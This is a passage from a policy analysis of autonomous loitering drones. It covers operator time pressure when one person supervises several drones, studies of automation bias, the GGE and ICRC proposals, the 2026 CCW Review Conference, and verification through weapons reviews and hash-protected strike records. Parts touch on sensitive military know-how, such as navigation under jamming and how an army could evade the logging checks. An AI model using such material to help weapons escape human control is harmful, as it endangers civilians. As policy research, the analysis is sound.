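| 50 m | 1.7 s | None | 60 pixels | 17 pixels |

At 300 m the operator has time to think, but a person beside the truck is a speck. At 100 m the operator may make out a person, though probably not whether their hands are raised, and has less than a second to call off the strike. A better lens, or a second drone filming from nearby, would give a clearer image. The crew could also set the drone to require approval while it is circling, before it dives. The operator can then take as long as the battery lasts and the target remains available, and use the last ten seconds only to check that nothing has changed.

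The time shrinks further if one person supervises several drones. Suppose each drone proposes a target every two minutes on average, at random moments, and the operator spends ten seconds on each proposal. The standard formulas for a queue of this kind give:

share of time busy = number of drones × 10 ÷ 120

average wait = share busy × 10 ÷ (2 × (1 − share busy))

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator looks |
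|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 1 second |
| 4 | 33% | 2.5 seconds |
| 8 | 67% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 25 seconds |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With eight drones, the average proposal waits ten seconds, which is the whole flight time in the example. If the drones keep circling until they get an answer, the delay only uses up time and battery. If they dive and attack unless somebody objects, many strikes will be over before the operator has looked at the proposals. The operator can shorten the queue by checking less carefully. Spending five seconds on each proposal instead of ten would cut the average wait with eight drones to just over one second.

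Under the Law Commission's approach to civil drones, a person who oversees several aircraft is still their remote pilot. This doesn't mean that person could judge eight targets properly, and an operator blamed for a strike may have had very little chance to prevent it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time and a clear picture, an operator may accept a machine's suggestions too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The operator may act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

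Automation bias can be fatal. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification software of American Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the crews' organisations had made a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

In an early version of a study they published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, and asked them to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The task's difficulty and the adviser's stated competence also mattered.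 If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators more confident without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

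There are other possible explanations. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The surveys were at least two years apart, and many people started using AI tools in that time. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited) who received a small amount of course credit. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it comes from a 12-minute survey in which mistakes harmed nobody.

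The experiment may also have been easier than approving a strike because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A pilot using the Bumblebee may see the software's green square before noticing the vehicle inside it, and so have no earlier judgement to compare it with. An army could copy the experiment by asking operators what they see before showing them the software's suggestion, though this would use up some of the ten seconds.

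Civilian research suggests that experience and motivation affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. Drone operators are trained and have a strong reason to care about the result, which should make them less prone to the bias, but they may also be tired, frightened and short of time, unlike most people in these studies.

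Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong. An operator who is used to its mistakes catches four of the five, so one wrong strike goes ahead. The developer then improves the software until only one proposal in 100 is wrong, but the operator now trusts it and catches only one error in five:

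5 × 0.2 = 1 wrong strike per 100 proposals

1 × 0.8 = 0.8 wrong strikes per 100 proposals

Suppose improved software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the crew becomes less vigilant, so the number of wrong strikes falls by only a fifth. If the crew lost less vigilance, the number would fall further. Testing the software alone therefore can't establish how many wrong strikes a crew will make with it.

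### Operators without the software also err

Supporters of automation reply that people make terrible mistakes without a machine's advice, and sometimes by ignoring it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

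People can make the wrong decision even with enough time and good pictures. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and mistook the driver's ordinary errands, such as loading water containers, for preparations for a bombing. Their strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general attributed it to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

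These cases show that human judgement is fallible, but they don't show that software would have done better overall. In Kabul, image recognition could have confirmed that the vehicle was a white Toyota without correcting the mistaken belief about its driver. The Vincennes crew should have trusted its system more, while the crews in the Patriot accidents should have trusted theirs less.

A useful comparison would give the same set of targets to operators alone, to software alone, and to operators who must approve the software's proposals, then count the wrong strikes in each group. The surveys by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues measure how people respond to advice, so they can't provide this comparison. If operators accept whatever the software proposes, they will do no better than the software alone. They can do better if they have information the software lacks, such as a patrol's recent report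 that refugees are using the road.

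## Proposed rules and whether compliance could be checked

An army can limit the damage from mistakes by a drone or its operator by restricting what the drone may attack, where and for how long. Most measures that governments have discussed in Geneva work this way. The GGE on LAWS set them out in detail in its draft of 18 December 2025, then changed them considerably before adopting its final report in September 2026.

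### What the December 2025 draft asked for

The draft called on states to restrict the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" of a weapon operating autonomously. It used "should" rather than "must". It also gave no figures, so an army might have complied with a limit of ten minutes or ten hours, as long as the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects.

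| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What a drone that searches for targets would need |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | A target profile restricted to certain objects, such as tanks |
| Limits on duration and area | A time when the search ends and a boundary the drone won't cross |
| Limit on the number of engagements | A cap on strikes |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | No way for the drone to widen its search or add a type of target without a person |
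| Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | A working link, or a device that makes the drone harmless by itself |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Good evidence of what the drone will hit in that place |

The proposed measures would not restrict an ordinary autopilot, because they apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets. A camera quadcopter could still hold position, follow waypoints and fly home when its battery runs low.

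The limits would, however, depend on the autopilot. Suppose a commander confines a search to a square 2 km on each side, and jamming then cuts off the satellite signal. With a velocity error of 0.5 m/s, the drone's estimated position could be wrong by 900 m after half an hour. To be sure that the drone stays inside the square, the commander would have to set its boundary 900 m further in on every side:

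2 km − (2 × 0.9 km) = 0.2 km

That leaves a square of 0.04 km², or 1% of the original area. If map matching keeps the error to 15 m, the drone can search 97% of the original area. A limit on where a weapon may attack can therefore require more automation in its navigation.

A cap on the number of engagements has little effect on a single expendable drone, which can attack only once, but it matters if an army launches a hundred together. The draft described these limits as restricting "the scale of the operation", which supports applying one cap to all hundred.

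"Mission parameters" is a broader term. An autopilot constantly adjusts its route for wind and updates its estimates of sensor errors, but these changes don't affect what the drone attacks. A drone that finds no tanks and starts accepting trucks as targets would clearly breach the measure. So would one whose software learns a new target profile in flight, since the draft specifically mentioned real-time machine learning.

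Armies could satisfy the wording of the deactivation measure with either a link to the drone or a self-destruct timer alone, but the choice matters greatly to bystanders. A crew with a link can call off an attack if a bus stops beside the target, while a timer only limits how long the danger lasts.

### What the final report kept

A week after the GGE adopted its report, France said the report lacked, among other measures, legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Hours before the adoption, Turkey had still described paragraph 36D in terms of mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Negotiators therefore probably removed or weakened the limits on changing mission parameters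 on the last evening.

France did not list duration, area or deactivation among the omissions, which suggests that the provisions on them survived in some form. But Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, so these provisions may be weaker than in December. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

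Turkey also said that the report creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. Even the remaining measures are therefore proposals for a future instrument.

### The ICRC's additional limits

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft of the report as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions.

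One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces and armed groups could acquire them.

This rule would prohibit a loitering drone that attacks anything shaped like a person, even in a trench full of enemy soldiers, but not one that attacks tanks, even though there are people inside them. Motorcycles are a harder case because a camera sees the rider as well as the machine, so a profile of a moving motorcycle arguably represents a person too.

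The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would rule out attacks on objects that are lawful targets only while an army uses them, such as a bus carrying soldiers. Harpy could comply, but the truck-hunting quadcopter could not if its target profile also fits requisitioned civilian trucks.

The rule would still let an army attack civilian vehicles carrying enemy soldiers if a drone operator picks the target. The objection that the enemy could protect its soldiers by moving them in such vehicles is therefore strongest where jamming prevents an operator from picking targets.

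The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its paper, it urged governments to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, along with a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The same drone could meet this standard over an empty valley but not over a market town. A drone that changes its own target profile after launch would probably not meet it anywhere.

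### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held in Geneva in November, gave the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol.

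Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian plan for fifteen negotiating days in each of the two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for a draft in 2027.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how these plans were scaled back on the final night. By about two o'clock the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been removed.

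Campaigners and journalists give several figures for how many states support a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the GGE's text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026. During the conference the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or being *open to* negotiating one. Automated Decision Research belongs to the same campaign, so its count is not an independent check.

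| Count | What the governments supported | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Negotiations based on the GGE's text | Joint statement, September 2025 |
| Over 70, of which 66 are CCW parties | Negotiations based on the GGE's text | Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 |
| 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | Negotiations on "an instrument" | Vote in a UN General Assembly committee, 29 October 2026 |

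The UN resolution had the most supporters and was the vaguest proposal. The quoted passage doesn't require the instrument to be binding, so a government that wants only voluntary guidelines could have voted for it. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The 66 CCW parties are just over half of the convention's 128, far short of consensus.

### The arguments over a treaty

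Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a March Reuters article carried by ThePrint. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Whether autonomous weapons reduce harm depends on what they replace. A drone that recognises tanks may well endanger fewer civilians than a barrage of unguided shells, but a pilot using a fibre-optic drone might endanger fewer still. Even if autonomous weapons reduced harm on average, that would not justify every target profile.

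The United States favours voluntary norms. It told the same meeting that the group needed several years of expert work on how existing rules apply, and proposed that governments share information about their practice. Its best argument is that the technology changes quickly, so a hasty treaty could cover the wrong weapons. But if experts need years to work out how the law applies to these weapons, soldiers using them now have little guidance.

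Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the existing rules for human decisions. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. One army might require a loitering drone's crew to confirm each target, while another treated the decision to launch as enough human control, and both could claim to comply.

European governments agree on using the CCW but differ on what it should produce. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work with others on one that everybody could support. It wanted a combination of bans and regulations, and more expert work on the gaps it had listed. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. Britain stressed preserving the consensus reached in September, since an agreement means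 more if the main military powers are part of it.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It argues, mainly on humanitarian grounds, that new limits on targets would protect people whom a sensor cannot reliably recognise as civilian, wounded or surrendering. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" because armies are already using this technology. Before the conference, the campaign had urged governments to reject a mandate with no specified outcome, calling it a "meaningless waste of resources".

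The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, answered that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world. The mandate keeps the United States and Russia in the talks but lets either of them block a binding text in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider a process outside the CCW, Reuters reported. Governments took that route for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty, citing the military threat. Countries could leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason, particularly if it banned weapons that work under jamming.

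The United States and China also discussed military AI that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase specifies what the human must do, so a person who only launches a truck-hunting quadcopter might satisfy both.

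### One drone, two programs

If governments agreed on binding limits, an inspector could count the drones in a hangar but could not tell by looking which ones search for targets, because a software update can add that ability to a drone that had used its camera only for navigation.

Treaties that limit nuclear missiles have relied partly on things that are hard to hide, such as silos, which take months to build and are visible from satellites. By contrast, a drone's owner can change its software in minutes. An inspector could compare the installed program with an approved copy, but the owner could install another version after the visit.

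Governments are also reluctant to show anyone the code. Turkey put on record that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data. Armies have good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise its tanks. Checks by foreign inspectors are therefore much less likely than checks within each army.

### Weapons reviews

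Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The organisation Article 36 takes its name from this provision.

For a loitering drone, reviewers would start with the intended use, then examine what the target profile matches, how often it matches civilian objects, and what happens if the link fails. They might approve the drone for use against radars in open country but forbid its use near towns. Such conditions help only if the crew receives them as orders or the software enforces them.

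A review normally takes place before an army fields a weapon, but the weapon's software may change every few weeks. The December draft addressed this by calling for reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An update that steadies the camera wouldn't normally need a review, but lowering the certainty threshold for a match could require one, even if the developer changed only one number. The call for these reviews was among the measures that France said were missing from the final report. The United States said the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

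Frequent software updates make compliance harder to check. A developer that issues an update every two weeks produces 26 versions a year, but a team that needs a month for each full review can examine only 12. An army could instead run every update through a standard set of test images and do a full review only when the results change. This would work reasonably well if the images resembled the places where the drone would fly.

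Reviews also give other countries little proof, because each government reviews its own weapons and the protocol does not require it to publish the result. Several countries that make small drones, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, are not parties to the protocol, although the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

Armies can build some of the checks into their purchases. At a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented procurement as the stage where armies specify the human role and conduct legal reviews. A contract could require the developer to report every change to the targeting software. But front-line units that buy or modify their own drones could bypass such a contract.

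### Tamper-evident records

Another approach is to check the attack instead of the drone. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that states keep records showing human control of attacks, protected by cryptographic codes that would reveal later changes. For a small drone, a system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The control station records the picture the operator saw, the command they gave, the time and the operator's identity.
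2. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the record.
3. The army keeps the record secret but promptly sends the hash to an outside body.
4. If investigators later question an attack, the army shows them the record. They calculate the hash again and compare it with the one the outside body holds.

If the hashes match, that proves nobody has changed the record since the army sent the original hash. The outside body learns nothing about the target from the hash, which answers much of the objection about military secrets.

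Inspectors could also check a random sample. Suppose that an army reports 10,000 attacks, that 1% of them had no human command, and that an inspector would recognise any such case from its record. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The assumption that the inspector would recognise the case is weak. An army could fabricate a command before calculating the hash, or leave an attack out of the reports. A short deadline for sending the hash or a requirement for video from a second drone would make fabrication harder, but neither would reliably expose an army that controlled all the equipment and was determined to cheat.

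If the link is lost after an operator has locked on to a truck and the drone continues, the control station has a record of the truck but not of what the drone hit. Any record on board may be destroyed with the drone. Even a complete, unaltered record can't show that the operator understood the picture, but it could show, for example, that they had two seconds to look at it, which would be useful evidence in a dispute over whether their control was meaningful.

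### Components and open-source code

Governments could also restrict drone parts, but this is difficult for cameras, processors and autopilots because farmers, surveyors and rescue teams use the same ones. Sanctions have not kept foreign commercial electronics out of Russian drones. Controls on warheads and military fuzes would burden fewer people because these parts have far fewer civilian uses, but such controls would affect hand-flown drones as much as autonomous ones.

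Software is even harder to control. Anyone can download PX4 or ArduPilot, and a government can't recall existing copies. A ban on these autopilots would harm civilian users without addressing target selection, which other software handles. Programs that recognise people and vehicles are also widely available, and rescue teams may use them to find missing walkers. India told the September meeting that rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses, or stigmatise the technology.

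Supporters of a treaty can reply that it need not ban any code. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and in amounts suited to them, so factories can keep using many chemicals that could also serve as weapons. A rule on drones could similarly apply only when somebody connects recognition software to a weapon and lets it start an attack. Compliance may be harder to check than under the Convention, because chemical inspectors can visit declared plants and take samples, while a deleted program may leave no trace.

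A captured drone can provide some evidence if its memory survives. Investigators might find a search mode, which would help to show that the drone could select targets, but not that anyone had used the mode. Software that recognises people would be more ambiguous, because a drone needs it both to attack people and to break off an attack when a bystander appears. Investigators would have to establish what the drone does after it detects someone.

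Governments have adopted weapons rules without any way to verify compliance. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and no army has fielded such lasers on a large scale. A ban can discourage companies from advertising a weapon and armies from training with it, and it gives soldiers a clear reason to report violations. But blinding lasers offered armies much less than a cheap drone that can find its own target under jamming, so armies would be more tempted to break a ban on such drones.
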